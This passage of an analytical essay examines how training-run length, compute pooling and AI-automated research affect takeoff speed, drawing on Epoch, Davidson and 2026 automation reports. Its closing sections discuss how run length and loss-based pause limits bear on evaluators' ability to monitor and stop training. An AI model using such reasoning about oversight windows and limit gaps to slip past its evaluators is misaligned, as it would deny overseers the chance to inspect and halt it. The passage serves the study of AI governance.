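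The lead also depends on whose chips go into the pool. If a state took chips from the leading developers, they would fall behind the fivefold trend, but if it didn't, they could catch up within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At fourfold growth a year, OpenAI alone would have 20 million by about October 2027.

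Merging companies would be a smaller change than pooling the world's chips. A three-month training run reaches the utilization limit at about 6.4 million H100s running at 40% utilization, nearly four times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Below that number, a merged company could train faster by combining its chips.

### Does training time slow a takeoff?

People who study the future of AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Whether that takes weeks or years affects how much anyone else could do about it. Some of the disagreement about takeoff speed is over whether more chips could cause a sudden jump in capability.

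One argument for a slower takeoff is that training steps must happen in order. An actor can acquire chips overnight, at least on paper, but would still need months to pretrain a new model. Rivals could use those months to pool their own chips, and governments could negotiate or intervene. The actor would also struggle to keep the project secret, because most of the chips are already in use and customers would notice if their services stopped.

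However, the actor could use a large pool for more than a single run. If it gave 6.4 million chips to a three-month run, it would have 13.6 million left, eight times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. It could use these to run experiments, generate training data or run many more copies of existing models. Experiments are training runs too, so they have a minimum length, but it is short for small ones. At the utilization limit, a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes about two days and a 10²³ FLOP run about five hours.

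Cotra uses a simple model of research in which researchers' labour and computation for experiments matter equally. In that model, eight times the computation speeds up progress by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8. If algorithms would otherwise improve 3x a year, using the 13.6 million chips for experiments would bring an extra 1.7-fold gain in efficiency in three months, while adding them to the main run would raise its computation 2.5-fold. After about five and a half months, the experiments would give the larger gain.

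That comparison is rough. The 2.8 is too low because OpenAI did not use its whole fleet for experiments, but good ideas would become harder to find. The better algorithms would help only the next pretraining run. Still, it is hard to see why an actor would leave the surplus chips idle, so the minimum length of one run does not by itself determine the delay or the speed of a takeoff.

A developer can also improve its models a great deal between pretraining runs. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in OpenAI's published data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining loss although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. A state with 20 million chips could apply the same methods to an existing model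 from the first day.

Nobody knows how far those methods would go without a better pretrained model underneath. OpenAI returned to improving pretraining in 2026, and capability has risen quickly since. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data. Gains that need new pretraining are therefore delayed by several months, and other gains by much less. A rival could respond within those months by starting its own run, but a treaty would probably take longer to negotiate.

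### Retraining when AI does the research

AI systems that improve AI might lead to a faster takeoff. Once they can do all the research, better algorithms would produce better AI researchers, which would find better algorithms sooner. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, call this a software intelligence explosion. But if each new generation has to train from scratch, training time could slow this down.

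Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (Forethought, 2025) begins with a short theoretical argument based on how many times algorithms must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. Davidson's very rough estimate is five, though the number could be as low as two or above ten. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time. They can do this with one more doubling in efficiency, which lets them train an equally capable model with half the computation. The total rises from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

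The argument assumes that half the computation takes half the time. Davidson notes that retraining could slow progress much more if developers cannot parallelise training enough. The square law gives an idea of how much. At the limits on parallelism, halving the training time requires cutting computation to a quarter, which takes two doublings of efficiency instead of one. The total is then seven doublings, and acceleration takes 40% longer than without retraining. In the extreme case where one doubling of efficiency doubles the pace of research, retraining raises the total from one doubling to two ordinarily, and to three at the limits on parallelism.

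Davidson's second method, a set of spreadsheet models, gives much longer delays. The models start just after the first AI able to automate AI research has finished training, using 10²⁹ FLOP, and algorithms are doubling in efficiency about every month. Half the computation then goes to research and half to continual retraining. The table gives the time until capability becomes infinite in the model, which represents some very high level of capability in reality.

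| Doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | Retraining after a 100-day run | Retraining after a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining roughly triples the time if the first run takes 100 days and doubles it if the run takes 30. Davidson attributes the gap between the two methods to their starting points. The theoretical argument assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so runs are already short when AI takes over the research, whereas the spreadsheet assumes that automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long.

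Faster algorithmic progress would give a developer good reason to shorten training runs. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a run's methods fall about 10% further behind with each month of training. At 10x a year, they fall 21% behind. If algorithms become twice as good every month, the waiting model gives a best run of about six weeks, compared with about three months at the latency wall. Faster progress therefore shortens the best run, but it also increases the loss from each month of training that the developer cannot avoid.

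But the short runs in the spreadsheet would be difficult. Training with 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would take 29 million H100s at 40% utilization, more than the world had in May 2026, and that much computation is about four times the utilization limit for a run of that length. Doing it in 30 days would take 97 million H100s, and the computation would be 46 times the limit. Both runs are well below the latency wall, so neither is impossible, but many chips would be idle much of the time. The 100-day column is therefore more realistic for a first model of that size. Better algorithms could later reduce both the computation and the training time.

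The model may also exaggerate the delay because it leaves out more efficient ways of running models and improvements in later training, neither of which requires restarting training from scratch. Davidson thinks these could still allow a very fast takeoff. He calls the work a rough research note, and its exact figures in months deserve little weight. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a fuller model by Davidson and Houlden, adds a limit to how efficient software can become and diminishing returns to parallel labour. A shortage of training data could also slow the loop, but Forethought looked for strong data bottlenecks and doubts they would stop progress from accelerating.

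### Research acceleration in late 2026

Reports from November 2026 help show whether automation is arriving gradually or suddenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the gain may come from better delegation.

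By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. That change took six months, about the length of two large training runs. If the rest of the work followed as quickly, developers would have time for only a few runs before full automation, and little time to adjust how long those runs last. This is closer to Davidson's spreadsheet than to his gradual case.

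From METR's study, which found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights the conclusion that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

Training time could become a bottleneck as AI speeds up research. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may be working about ten times as fast with AI, and staff themselves estimate around 12 times. Suppose a new model used to take nine months of research followed by three months of training. If research became ten times as fast, the cycle would shrink from twelve months to 3.9, so models would arrive only about three times as often. Even if research took no time, the three months of training would keep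 models from arriving more than four times as often.

The margin may already be smaller at OpenAI. gw infers that five or six months separated two of its recent pretrained models, while outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. If research and training happened one after the other, even instant research could shorten that gap only by a factor of about 1.6. In practice they overlap, and a company can train several models at once. Long training runs would then leave each model with older methods without lengthening the gaps between releases.

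There are also reasons to doubt that research will speed up as much as the forecasts suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. One benchmark-based estimate is that AI can complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times Naam's figure for OpenAI's internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. OpenAI's researchers also complained about agents' judgement, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce important pretraining ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

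Training time will soon account for a large share of the delay if Cotra is right, but it will matter less if Naam is right that research will remain the slow part of the cycle for longer.

### Run length and oversight

Long runs could give inspectors and evaluators more time. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic examined the company's research, not a model in training, but a study of that length would take up most of a three-month run and only about a quarter of a 9.4-month one. Evaluators could test several checkpoints during a longer run and still have time to act on what they found.

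With 20 million chips, either run in the example would pass 10²⁷ FLOP, the size of the largest known runs, within two days. The unfinished model would be much weaker at that point than a finished one trained with the same computation, because it would have learned from too little text for its size. Even so, a rule based on computation alone would give almost no warning.

Developers could also use pretraining loss to decide when to stop training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes loss as a common measure for safety standards. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, describes how this could work. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Software measures loss throughout training, so a developer could pause at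 a limit, save a checkpoint and continue later.

Such a limit would be easier to apply during a long run, when loss falls slowly enough for people to examine the model between thresholds. But it would not cover reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or to spend the pause finding better training methods. Loss also depends on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens, so inspectors could not directly compare different companies' figures.

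Short runs also make oversight easier. If a developer trains three models in nine months instead of one, evaluators can study each finished model, and perhaps its use by the public, before the next one is ready. One long run leaves a larger gap between the last model they understand and the new one. The extra months of a long run are useful mainly if evaluators have access to checkpoints and the authority to stop the run, because otherwise they just wait longer for the first proper test.

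Faster research would leave evaluators with less time per run. At the fastest pace that Cotra's calculation implies, the best length for a run would be only 3.3 months, and evaluators would have to finish within that time. They may not be able to speed up their work with AI as easily as developers can. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).
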